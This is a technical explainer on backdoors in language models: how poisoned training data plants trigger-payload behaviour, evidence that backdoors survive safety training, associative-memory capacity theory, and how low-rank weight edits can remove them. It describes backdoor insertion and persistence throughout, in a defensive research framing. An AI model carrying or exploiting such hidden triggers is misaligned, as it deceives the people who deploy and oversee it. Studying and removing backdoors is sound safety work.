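# Can Backdoors Be Stored in a Model's Weights So That Low-Rank Edits Miss Them?

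## Backdoors, weight matrices and low-rank edits

A backdoor in a language model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Someone who finds a backdoor would want to remove it with a small, targeted change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and leave the rest of the model alone. Such an edit can miss the backdoor if it is confined to one layer or aimed along the wrong direction, because several layers can carry the same backdoor and ordinary knowledge shares the same weights. But when researchers knew the trigger and repeated a very small edit through many layers, they removed most of the backdoors they tried, so the hard part seems to be finding the right edit rather than the lack of one.

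In an invented example, a shop uses a help-desk model to decide on refunds, which its policy allows for 30 days. Someone who supplied part of the training data secretly added examples where "copper heron" appears before the request and the answer approves the refund whatever the date. The trained model refuses to refund a year-old kettle unless the customer writes "copper heron" before the request. The phrase is called the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on, here approving a refund against the shop's policy, is called the payload.

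Two numbers describe such a model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If testers put "copper heron" before 200 requests that the policy rules out and the model approves 196, the ASR is 98%. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model handles correctly. If it handles 180 out of 200 correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If the model would also have scored 90% without the poisoned examples, the shop's staff have no reason to look for a backdoor.

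Backdoors that researchers have built for testing look much the same. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to name capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The models then agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. The attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 88%. That trigger is four tokens long, where tokens are the word pieces a model works with. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so a tester trying four-token phrases at random would have about six billion billion to choose from.

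### Backdoors that outlast further training

More training is the usual remedy for bad behaviour in a model, but it doesn't reliably remove backdoors. In the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

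Later work has made that result look less general. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication on five backdoored Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates worked fully or mostly on four. However, the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, which suggests that the pirate training had only suppressed it. One 8-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor through every removal attempt that left it usable. Resistance to removal depended on the base model, the optimiser and how the training data was prepared, and some of these effects were the opposite of the 2024 findings. The researchers concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to install than the original study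 implied.

Planting a backdoor takes little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In another experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, similar-looking phrases did not set off the backdoor, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors last through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and found that backdoors from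 pretraining could survive the later training, more strongly in the larger of their models.

So a defender may well have a model with a backdoor that was easy to insert and that further training will not remove. The obvious next step is to edit the weights directly, and whether that can work depends on how the weights store the backdoor.

### How a layer reads and writes

A transformer, the network design behind today's language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it up through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and writes by multiplying the result by another matrix and adding it back:

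new stream = old stream + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A backdoor can therefore be spread across many layers. In the refund model, for example, an early layer could write a "copper heron is present" signal that a dozen later layers read, and each of those could add a small push towards approval.

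The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and behave much like a lookup table. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) took 160 rows from the first feed-forward matrices of a 16-layer model and showed human annotators the 25 text fragments that activated each row most strongly. The annotators found a recognisable pattern for every row, such as text ending in a particular word or text about television shows. Each row is paired with a vector in the second matrix, and the layer's output is the sum of these vectors, weighted by how strongly the input matches each row's pattern. A typical input activates hundreds of rows at once.

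Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use a slightly different picture, which goes back to work by Kohonen and by Anderson in 1972 and suits backdoors better. Take the second matrix alone and call it W. The whole vector that enters W is the key, the vector that W should return for it is the value, and W stores many such pairs, or associations, by satisfying W × key ≈ value for all of them together. A backdoor in this picture is an association whose key appears when the trigger is in the input and whose value pushes the model towards the payload. (Attention also has things called keys and values. They are unrelated.)

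### A memory with nine numbers

A 3×3 matrix can show how this storage works. Suppose an ordinary refund question produces the key a = (1, 0, 0), with the value (0, 1, 0), and the phrase "copper heron" produces the key t = (0, 1, 0), with the value p = (0, 0, 3). The third output number then measures the payload.

To store a pair, write the value as a column, write the key as a row, and multiply them. The result, the outer product, is a full matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the value times the j-th number of the key. Multiplying this matrix by its own key returns the value (for a key of length one), and multiplying it by a key at right angles returns zero. Adding the outer products of both pairs gives

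```
0  0  0
1  0  0
0  3  0
```

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts through. A single outer product has rank one, and this sum has rank two. Any matrix also has singular directions, which are input directions at right angles to one another, ordered by strength. Each has a matching output direction, and its strength is called the singular value. In this matrix the strongest input direction is t, with strength 3, and the next is a, with strength 1. The singular directions match the stored associations, so simply subtracting the outer product of p and t removes the backdoor.

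They stop coinciding once keys overlap. Suppose another kind of ordinary question has the key c = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which points partly along t, and the value (5, 0, 0). Adding its outer product gives

```
0  3  4
1  0  0
0  3  0
```

The trigger key now returns (3, 0, 3), which is the payload plus an unwanted 3 from the new association. That disturbance is interference. It runs the other way as well, since c returns (5, 0, 1.8), its own value with a trace of payload. (How many pairs a matrix can take before interference ruins recall is its capacity, the matter of the next section.) Three different edits, each of rank one, do quite different things to this memory:

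| Edit | Trigger key t returns | Ordinary key c returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 3) | (5, 0, 1.8) |
| Subtract the outer product of p and t | (3, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Stop the matrix reading along t | (0, 0, 0) | (3.2, 0, 0) |
| Delete the strongest singular direction | (−0.6, 0, 1.4) | (0.2, 0, −0.4) |

Subtracting the stored pair works best, but the defender has to know both the key and the value. A projection edit, which stops the matrix from reading along t, requires only the key, but it weakens the ordinary association by about a third. A defender who knows neither might delete the strongest singular direction, hoping the backdoor is there. This leaves nearly half the payload working and almost eliminates the ordinary answer, because the strongest direction is now a blend of t and c that lies much closer to c. All three edits are rank one, and the last one misses much of the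 backdoor because it removes the wrong direction.

A projection edit can also stop a matrix from writing along a chosen output direction. Blocking the third output number here would match the ideal edit exactly, since no ordinary association uses it. The same approach might work less well on the shop's model, which also has to approve refunds that customers are owed and may use the same direction to do so.

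### LoRA and the weight change

The matrices in large models are thousands of numbers wide, yet fine-tuning can work with changes of very low rank. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation in *LoRA*, which made such changes routine. The trainer freezes a matrix W₀ and learns a small addition BA, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. B has only r columns and A only r rows, so BA is a sum of r outer products and has rank at most r. For GPT-3, with matrices of full rank 12,288, a rank of one or two could be enough. At rank two, the trainer learns about 49,000 numbers per square matrix instead of 151 million.

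LoRA matters to a defender because it makes the weight change (the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones) low-rank by construction. If a backdoor came in through LoRA, subtracting BA from each matrix removes it completely. This also removes everything else the fine-tuning taught, and the defender needs a trusted copy of the original model to work out what to subtract. The defender may also be able to use subtler traces. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) builds on a 2024 finding by Shuttleworth and colleagues that LoRA leaves a matrix with strong singular directions unlike any in the original, whereas full fine-tuning (which retrains all the weights) does not. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) projects suspicious directions out of the weight change, a method that belongs with the removal experiments further on.

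### Rank and the number of layers

People often call an edit "small" without saying whether they mean that it has low rank or that it changes few layers. An edit's rank is the number of directions in which it changes a matrix. A low-rank edit can change matrices throughout the network, while a layer-local edit, confined to one layer or a few neighbouring ones, can change every number in the matrices it reaches.

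A low-rank edit can change one matrix or many. The fact-editing method of Meng and colleagues makes a rank-one change to one matrix in one middle layer, which is enough to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. The backdoor removal method in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) edits two matrices in each layer from 12 to 34, 46 in total, with a change of at most rank five to each. It lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from about 99% to 5% or less, on models that had mostly acquired their backdoors through LoRA.

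Khilar found traces of the trigger in a set of early-layer matrices and reset all of those matrices to their original values, with no limit on the rank of the edit. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 97%.

These two results come from different models and different backdoors, so they are not a controlled comparison. They do show why the failure of a low-rank edit is ambiguous. If a rank-one edit in a single layer misses the backdoor, the rank may have been too low, or other layers may have stored the same association. To tell which, an experimenter has to raise the rank in that layer and, separately, repeat the rank-one edit in more layers.

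### Existence, search and damage

Whether low-rank edits "work" is really three questions, and a study can answer one of them while assuming another away.

An edit that removes the backdoor always exists if its size is unlimited, since restoring the original weights would do it. The interesting question is whether one exists when the rank and the set of layers are fixed. In the nine-number memory, a rank-one edit removes the backdoor even though the keys overlap.

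Kim and colleagues assume that the defender already knows the trigger, and can therefore run the same prompts with and without it and compare the residual streams. The shop doesn't know the trigger, so it can't do this. Reading the weights may help: Khilar's method identified one of the trigger's tokens in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect model. But resetting the matrices that revealed the trigger still left ASR at 97%, so a defender who identifies the trigger may still not know which weights to change.

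An edit can bring ASR to zero by wrecking the model, so a removal figure means little without a measure of collateral damage, which is how far the edit changes the model on inputs without the trigger. Kim and colleagues track benchmark scores, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and how far its next-token probabilities move on clean prompts. They measure that movement against the backdoored model, the only one their defender has. By this measure, even the ideal edit in the table causes some damage, because it removes the stray 1.8 of payload from the ordinary question, which should have had none.

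## How many associations one matrix can hold

The nine-number memory held three associations, and two of them already interfered badly. Weight matrices in real models are far wider. Their capacity matters for backdoors because a nearly full matrix might have room for only one copy of a backdoor, or might be able to store one only by visibly degrading its other associations. In the standard theory, a square matrix 1,000 numbers wide can hold about 46,500 associations, or one for every 21 or so weights.

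### Signal and interference

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, both described the memory built in the last section, a sum of outer products. Anderson had nerve cells in mind. If each connection strengthens in proportion to the activity at its two ends, the connections together form this matrix. For n keys k and values v, each d numbers long, it is

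W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

where kᵀ is the key written as a row. Multiplying W by one of its own keys gives

W kᵢ = vᵢ (kᵢ·kᵢ) + Σ vⱼ (kⱼ·kᵢ), summed over every other pair j

The dot product kⱼ·kᵢ measures how much two keys overlap. The first term is the signal, which is the right value multiplied by the key's squared length, and the second is the interference. Kohonen pointed out that keys at right angles don't interfere. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d such keys, so a matrix 1,000 wide could hold only 1,000 associations without interference.

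To hold more associations, a matrix needs keys that overlap a little. In the usual theory, keys and values are random vectors of length about one. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, two random vectors are almost at right angles. Their dot product is around 1/√d, positive or negative, which is about 0.03 when d is 1,000.

The harm these small overlaps do depends on what counts as recall. If the matrix has to return the value itself, the interference is a sum of n − 1 vectors, each shrunk to about 1/√d of its length and pointing in a random direction, so its total length is about √(n/d). Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, use the squared length and get a noise-to-signal ratio of n/d, which means that noise equals signal when the memory holds as many pairs as it has dimensions.

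Picking the next token is an easier task for a language model. The model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary against the vector it has computed, and the right token only has to score highest. The interference points in no particular direction, so only about 1/√d of its length falls along any one candidate. Each score therefore has noise of about (√n)/d, compared with a signal of about 1 for the correct value. With 10,000 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, the interference is about three times as long as the signal but typically shifts a candidate's score by only 0.1.

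### Beating the largest competitor

A shift of 0.1 sounds harmless, but the correct value has 9,999 competitors and has to beat the luckiest of them. The largest of n random scores with typical size σ is about σ√(2 log n), using the natural logarithm. For 10,000 pairs that comes to 0.43, comfortably below 1. For 100,000 pairs it comes to 1.5, so the correct value usually loses. The limit lies where the largest competitor just reaches the correct score:

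(√n/d) × √(2 log n) = 1, or d² = 2 n log n

This argument is rough because it treats the scores as independent, but Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that the answer is exact in the limit of large n and d. Some matrix almost certainly recalls all n pairs if d² is above 2 n log n by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly no matrix does if d² is below it by any fixed percentage.

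The second half is harder because it must rule out every possible matrix. Perfect recall means that n(n − 1) differences, each a correct score minus a competitor's score, are all positive. Barnfield and colleagues showed that below the threshold there are positive weights that make the weighted sum of these differences zero for every matrix. Positive numbers with positive weights can't sum to zero, so at least one difference must be zero or negative.

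Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently reached the same threshold in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, using methods from statistical physics. They simplified the problem by giving each key its own fresh set of competitors, then calculated how the set of working matrices shrinks as the number of pairs grows. It shrinks to nothing when n log n/d² reaches 1/2, which is about 46,500 pairs for d = 1,000.

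That figure comes from a formula for infinitely large systems. In both groups' simulations, finite matrices stored noticeably more than it predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that a better approximation is d² = n(2 log n − 3 log log n), and a line fitted to their simulations had a slope of −2.97, close to the −3 the conjecture predicts. If this is right, the capacity at d = 1,000 would be about 67,000 rather than 46,500. The threshold is therefore a good guide to how capacity grows, but only a rough estimate of the capacity of any particular matrix.

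A matrix in the middle of a network may also not need perfect recall, because later layers can refine its output. Barnfield and colleagues analyzed a weaker requirement, that the correct value beat the average of its strongest competitors. If the average covers the top 1% of competitors, their formula gives about 123,000 pairs at d = 1,000, all but a vanishing share of which meet the requirement. A memory well past the threshold therefore still returns a lot of usable information.

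### A plain sum and an optimised memory

The threshold applies to the best possible matrix, and the plain sum of outer products holds considerably fewer pairs. Barnfield and colleagues proved that this sum recalls every pair once d² exceeds 8 n log n, and they say the constant 8 cannot be lowered. At d = 1,000, the limit is about 13,200 pairs.

This is because interference affects the correct scores too. Each correct score is 1 plus noise of the same size as the competitors', and with n keys, the lowest correct score falls below 1 by about as much as the highest competing score rises. The gap has to cover both the drop and the rise, so the noise must be half as large. Halving √n/d for the same number of pairs requires doubling d, which quadruples d².

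An optimised memory avoids most of this waste. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices to store as many pairs as possible. The competitors' scores still followed the bell curve that random interference produces, but the correct scores had shifted. The group's theory predicts that, below capacity, the correct scores cluster just above the level of the largest competitor. In the plain sum, some pairs clear that level by a wide margin while others fail to reach it.

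Barnfield and colleagues' proof includes an explicit method for evening out how strongly the pairs are stored. They store all the pairs as a plain sum in most of the dimensions, then list the few that fail or nearly fail. In the remaining dimensions, they add an extra outer product for each of these pairs, weighted by how much help it needs. The fraction of dimensions reserved for this goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows, but for 46,500 pairs in 1,000 dimensions their formula would reserve 743, so the method serves the proof but isn't practical at that size. The proof still shows that a memory can reach the optimum while remaining a sum of weighted outer products, with more weight on the associations that would otherwise be lost.

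### Matrices of limited rank

Many of the matrices that matter here have less than full rank. An attention head, for instance, squeezes the residual stream through a narrow space before it writes back. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated the threshold for matrices whose rank is a fixed fraction of d:

| Rank at d = 1,000 | Threshold for n log n/d² | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.31 | about 30,000 |
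| 500 | 0.46 | about 43,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | about 46,500 |

Cutting the rank to a quarter costs only about a third of the capacity. Their formula explains why. It equals half the share of total squared strength that the strongest singular directions of a large random matrix carry, and the strongest quarter of the directions carries about 62% of it. (The strongest half carries 89%, which gives a threshold closer to 0.45 than to the 0.46 they print.)

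The full-rank entry is proved for the memory described above, but the two limited-rank entries are only partly proved. Giorlandino and colleagues proved that the limited-rank formula is exact in a simplified problem, where each key has its own competitors, and that the original memory can store at least that many pairs. Nobody has proved that the original memory can't store more, although the two problems were indistinguishable in their simulations at every rank they tried. The 30,000 pairs at rank 250 are therefore a proven lower limit on capacity for large systems, and are conjectured to be the upper limit too.

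We can infer little from these results about LoRA updates of very low rank, because the theory applies only when the rank grows with d. Giorlandino and colleagues say their simplification clearly fails at a fixed small rank. This limitation hardly matters for a single backdoor, because rank one is enough to store it.

The calculation also shows that, at full rank and close to capacity, the memory's singular values follow the same smooth curve as those of a matrix of random numbers. With 46,500 associations and 1,000 singular directions, each direction must be a blend of many associations. A single overlap was enough to make the strongest direction differ from the backdoor in the nine-number memory, so there is no reason to expect any direction to match one association in a crowded memory with random keys.

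### Hopfield networks and dense memories

A Hopfield network, another kind of associative memory, can hold only about 0.14d patterns, or 140 at d = 1,000, even though it has about as many weights as the matrices above. It stores each pattern as a stable state, so repeated updates turn a damaged copy back into the original. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, attribute the lower capacity to the network having to reproduce the whole pattern, whereas a language model only has to pick the right item from a fixed list.

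By contrast, dense associative memories can hold a number of patterns that grows exponentially with d. They pass the overlap between the input and each stored pattern through a steep function, so the best match dominates the output. Zhong and colleagues show that attention works this way, since it weights each earlier token by an exponential of a dot product. But such a memory keeps every pattern separately instead of adding them all into one matrix, and attention keeps only the current text, which the model discards afterwards. A feed-forward layer, where lasting knowledge is stored, gains much less from its nonlinear step, which Zhong and colleagues estimate roughly halves the noise. A backdoor has to last from one conversation to the next, so it must be stored in the weights, where the lower capacity limits apply.

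### Evidence from trained transformers

This matters only if training produces matrices built from outer products. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect this. It shows that when a single matrix sits between fixed input and output vectors, gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it equal to its starting value plus a weighted sum of outer products of those vectors.

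Bietti and colleagues then trained a simplified two-layer transformer on text generated from Shakespeare's letter statistics. Within each sequence, certain letters were always followed by the same letter, but these pairings changed from one sequence to the next. The model had to learn the general statistics and copy pairings from earlier in the text. For each matrix, they listed the associations it should hold and tested whether the expected output scored highest for each key. When they trained the model on the copying task alone, its attention matrices acquired the predicted associations and accuracy became nearly perfect. When they trained everything together, two of the matrices later drifted from the predicted associations, perhaps because the feed-forward layer had also begun to use the attention layer's output.

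Nichani and colleagues tested capacity by training single matrices of various widths and increasing the number of pairs until accuracy fell below 99%. The number of weights needed to store n pairs grew as n log n, and two-layer networks followed the same rule. They also trained small one-layer transformers to answer questions about invented facts, using prompts in which a subject and a relation were mixed in with irrelevant tokens. Across many model shapes, the number of facts a model could learn rose in proportion to its total number of weights.

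They found that, on a set of 1,024 facts, models could make up for having few feed-forward weights with more attention weights, and vice versa, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the relevant tokens. So the same associations can be stored in either kind of matrix. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) accordingly treats attention's value and output matrices, together with the feed-forward layers, as a language model's associative memory. A defender who edits only the feed-forward layers is therefore assuming that training stored the backdoor there.

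These were small models on artificial tasks, mostly with random embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) finds that gradient descent on a finite training set can reach the best possible scaling in a one-layer transformer, but only under certain conditions. Nichani and colleagues leave open to what extent larger models store facts in the same way.

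### When the vectors are not random

The theory's weakest assumption is that keys and values are random. In trained language models, embeddings are concentrated in some directions, and related words have similar vectors. The vectors for "copper" and "bronze", for example, presumably overlap by far more than 0.03.

Giorlandino and colleagues note that if the vectors are random apart from being stretched along certain directions, the threshold stays the same, because the best matrix can undo the stretching. Clustering is a more serious problem. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a particular way of building a feed-forward layer from outer products and derives the margin between the correct score and the highest incorrect one for any arrangement of keys and values. The margin shrinks as either the keys or the values crowd together, and the predictions closely matched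 the paper's measurements.

They also found that a small transformer with an inserted fact-storing layer answered reliably only once the correct association's lead over the others was clearly above zero. Attention supplies the feed-forward layer with a slightly noisy key, so an association that wins narrowly in isolation can lose in use. Real capacity is therefore likely to be lower than the thresholds suggest, by an amount that depends on the model.

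*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives a rival account of where the facts are stored. The researchers trained a small transformer, including its embeddings. Each subject's embedding came to contain a blend of all the answers about that subject, and the feed-forward layer only selected the one that matched the question. To test this, they froze the layer and gave the subjects new embeddings suited to an entirely new set of facts. The frozen layer answered correctly, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done.

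If large models work partly like this, some of a backdoor could be stored in the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, and editing a later matrix would not remove that part. The two accounts require much the same total storage, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, and differ mostly in where that storage is. The researchers add that in real models the blending may happen in the middle layers, particularly for names several tokens long. "Copper heron" would be such a name.

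### Room for a backdoor

In the refund model, the trigger can appear before any request, so the vectors entering a matrix will differ from one conversation to the next. But a matrix acts separately on each part of a sum, so if those vectors all share a "copper heron" component, a single outer product keyed to that component covers them all. At d = 1,000, that is one of a possible 46,500 associations, or 0.002% of the capacity.

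Storing the same pair twice in one matrix only doubles its strength, because two identical outer products add up to one of double size. A redundant copy needs a different key, such as one for "heron" alone, or a different matrix. There is room for many of both. If a matrix already holds 20,000 ordinary associations, adding 100 more raises the interference in each score from 0.1414 to 0.1418. A hundred associations for one backdoor would take up about 0.2% of the matrix's capacity, and a large model has hundreds of matrices.

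Even an overfull matrix could hold a backdoor, because the threshold is for recalling every pair when all are stored at equal strength. With 100,000 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, the largest competing score is about 1.5, so most ordinary associations fail. An association stored at double strength scores about 2 and usually succeeds, while adding only about 0.06 to the payload's score on any other key. Lack of room therefore doesn't prevent a model from storing a backdoor redundantly, even in a single matrix.

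## Random damage and aimed edits in a linear memory

Spreading an association over a whole matrix protects it from random damage, but not from an edit calculated from its key. Suppose a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix is a plain sum of 10,000 outer products, one of which is a backdoor. Setting a random half of the entries to zero halves the payload's score and usually leaves the backdoor working. Changing every entry by about 1% of its typical size, in the right pattern, removes the backdoor completely.

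### Deleting weights at random

Because a complete matrix might need an impractical number of connections, Kohonen worked out what a memory loses when it has only a random sample of its entries. A score is the sum of d² terms, one for each entry, and each term is the entry times one number of the key times one number of the value. For the correct value, the terms from its own outer product are all positive and add up to about 1. The terms from the other pairs have random signs and add up to about (√n)/d.

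Now delete entries at random so that a fraction f survives. The positive terms add up to f. A sum of random signs grows only with the square root of the number of terms, so the interference falls to √f of its old size, and

signal-to-noise ratio after the damage = f/√f = √f times the ratio before

Losing half the weights therefore reduces the ratio to 71% of its original value. Capacity depends on the square of the ratio, so f × d² replaces d² in the capacity formulas. For the plain sum at d = 1,000, the limit drops from about 13,200 pairs to about 7,050. The new limit is slightly more than half the original because the logarithm in the formula also shrinks.

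A matrix holding 5,000 ordinary pairs and one backdoor stored at double strength would have these typical scores:

| Surviving entries | Correct ordinary value | Its largest competitor | Payload, for the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Random deletion is therefore a poor defence. By the time 90% of the entries have gone, many ordinary associations fail, while the strongly stored backdoor still scores about twice as high as its largest competitor. (In a transformer the absolute size matters too, because a payload of 0.20 has to compete with the undamaged output of other layers.)

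Kohonen also calculated how much random sampling distorts a recalled pattern. For a single stored pair whose key consists of 1s and −1s, about 100 surviving entries per output number keep the error to 10%, however long the key is. In a matrix 1,000 numbers wide, that is a tenth of the entries. In a small simulation, Kohonen stored two pictures of 140 points each, using 4,000 randomly placed connections instead of the roughly 19,500 in a complete matrix. A key resembling one picture recalled that picture with some parts missing.

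### Damaged Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network feeds its output back in as input, so damage could build up from one step to the next. Sompolinsky, in *Neural networks with nonlinear synapses and a static noise* (1986), treated randomly decayed connections as a fixed noise and calculated its effect on storage. Löwe and Vermet (2013), in *Capacity of an associative memory model on random graph architectures*, later proved that a network of N neurons that keeps each connection with probability p can store a number of patterns proportional to pN/log N and still repair inputs in which a fixed share of the entries is wrong. Halving the connections therefore halves the number of patterns the guarantee covers. The guarantee requires p to be at least some multiple of (log N)²/N, which rules out only very sparse networks.

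The loss is milder if the network only has to come close to the stored pattern. *Synapse efficiency diverges due to synaptic pruning following over-growth* (Mimura, Kimoto and Okada) uses the fact that random deletion acts like multiplying every connection by a noisy factor with variance (1 − f)/f. When very few connections survive, the network holds about 0.64 patterns per surviving connection of each neuron, compared with 0.14 in a complete network. In the paper's equations, feedback amplifies the interference between patterns but not the noise from deletion, which is probably why each remaining connection stores more. A weight matrix that a signal passes through once has no such feedback, so the proportional rule fits it better.

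Mimura and colleagues also analysed deleting the weights closest to zero instead of random ones. When a fraction f of the connections survives, the network holds 2|log f| times as many patterns as after random deletion, or about nine times as many when f is 1%. Engineers often compress models by removing small weights. If the Hopfield result carries over, this compression would be even less effective than random deletion at removing a backdoor.

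### Kanerva's sparse distributed memory

Some memories achieve the same resistance by making explicit copies. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) describes a design with a million storage locations, each with a random 1,000-bit address. To store a word, the memory adds a copy to each of the about 445 locations whose addresses are close enough to the word's address. To read the word, it adds up the contents of the same locations and takes a majority vote on each bit. The word's copies reinforce one another, while the other words in those locations tend to cancel out.

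With 10,000 words stored, Kanerva's formula gives a signal of 445 and noise of about 53, a ratio of 8.4. If half the locations fail, the signal falls to about 222 and the noise to 36. The ratio is then 6.1, or 73% of the original, close to the 71% for the matrix, and the chance of misreading any one bit stays below one in a billion. In *Notes on Implementation of Sparsely Distributed Memory*, Keeler and Denning (1986) expected the memory to work reliably with only 5 to 10% of its elements broken. A 10% loss of locations would lower the ratio only from 8.4 to 8.0.

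These figures may be optimistic. Brogliato, Chada and Linhares (2014), in *Sparse distributed memory*, simulated the design and found that it filled up much sooner than Kanerva's theory predicts, perhaps because some locations receive many more words than others. They also found that writing a word twice instead of once made it recoverable from much poorer cues. Presumably, a backdoor that training has reinforced many times is also recoverable from poorer cues.

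How well a memory withstands damage also depends on how the damage is distributed. *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories* examined hardware faults in Hopfield networks and concluded that they are not automatically fault tolerant, since the result depends heavily on the assumed faults and the stored data. Löwe and Vermet give an extreme case in which a network stores a single pattern and loses every connection between a small group of neurons and the rest. If the whole group starts in the wrong state, its members keep one another in that state and the network never corrects them. Isolating 100 neurons in a network of 10,000 means cutting only about 2% of the connections, whereas losing 2% at random would hardly affect the same network.

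### Correcting the output for one key

An aimed edit goes further and changes exactly what the matrix returns for one key. Let k be the trigger's key and y the output that the matrix should return for it. The difference between the present output and the desired one, Wk − y, is the correction. Choose any vector g whose dot product with k is 1, and set

W′ = W − (Wk − y)gᵀ

The edit subtracts one outer product, so it has rank one. Multiplying the new matrix by the trigger's key gives

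W′k = Wk − (Wk − y)(gᵀk) = Wk − (Wk − y) = y

The argument holds regardless of how W got its values. Whether training stored the association in ten entries or a million, as one outer product or the sum of fifty, the edited matrix still returns y.

Two of the edits to the nine-number memory were of this kind. Setting y = 0 and g along the trigger key removes the matrix's response to inputs along that key. Setting y to the current output minus the payload subtracts the stored pair.

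The edit can be a far smaller change to the matrix than random damage that has much less effect on the backdoor. One measure of a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. By this measure, the sum of 10,000 outer products at d = 1,000 has a size of about 100. Deleting half the entries is a change of size 71. Subtracting the backdoor's outer product is a change of size 1, which typically shifts entries of around 0.1 by 0.001.

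### Choosing what the edit reads

The vector g determines the collateral damage. For any other input key x, the edit changes the output by

W′x − Wx = −(Wk − y)(gᵀx)

So every input receives the same correction multiplied by its overlap with g. An input at right angles to g is unaffected, and an input with overlap 0.6 receives 60% of a correction it did not need.

The smallest edit uses g = k/(kᵀk). The dot product of g and k must be 1, so the length of g is at least 1/‖k‖, and it reaches that minimum only when g points along k. With this choice, if the keys have length one, the collateral damage is the overlap between the trigger's key and the ordinary key.

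A defender usually cares less about the size of the edit than about its effect on ordinary inputs. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over a sample of ordinary keys. This matrix records how strongly ordinary keys point in each direction, and is their covariance measured from zero instead of from the mean. The average squared overlap between g and an ordinary key is then gᵀCg. To make it as small as possible while keeping gᵀk = 1, Cg has to be a multiple of k, which gives

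g = C⁻¹k/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns g away from directions that ordinary inputs use heavily and towards those they hardly use.

Two-dimensional keys show the difference. Suppose all ordinary keys are (1, 0) and the trigger's key is (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. The smallest edit has g = (0.6, 0.8) and gives the ordinary input 0.6 of the correction. The careful edit has g = (0, 1.25). Its dot product with the trigger's key is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, as required, and its dot product with the ordinary key is 0. (Strictly, C has no inverse when every ordinary key is the same. If a few sampled inputs lie along the second direction, with an average squared size of 0.01, the formula gives g = (0.009, 1.24).)

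The table compares the edits for this trigger and for another whose key has an overlap of 0.99 with the ordinary key. Sizes and changes are given as multiples of the correction, and the last column is for an input that never appeared in the sample.

| Trigger key | Edit | Size | Change to (1, 0) | Change to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | Smallest | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Careful | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
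| (0.99, 0.14) | Smallest | 1 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| (0.99, 0.14) | Careful | 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 |

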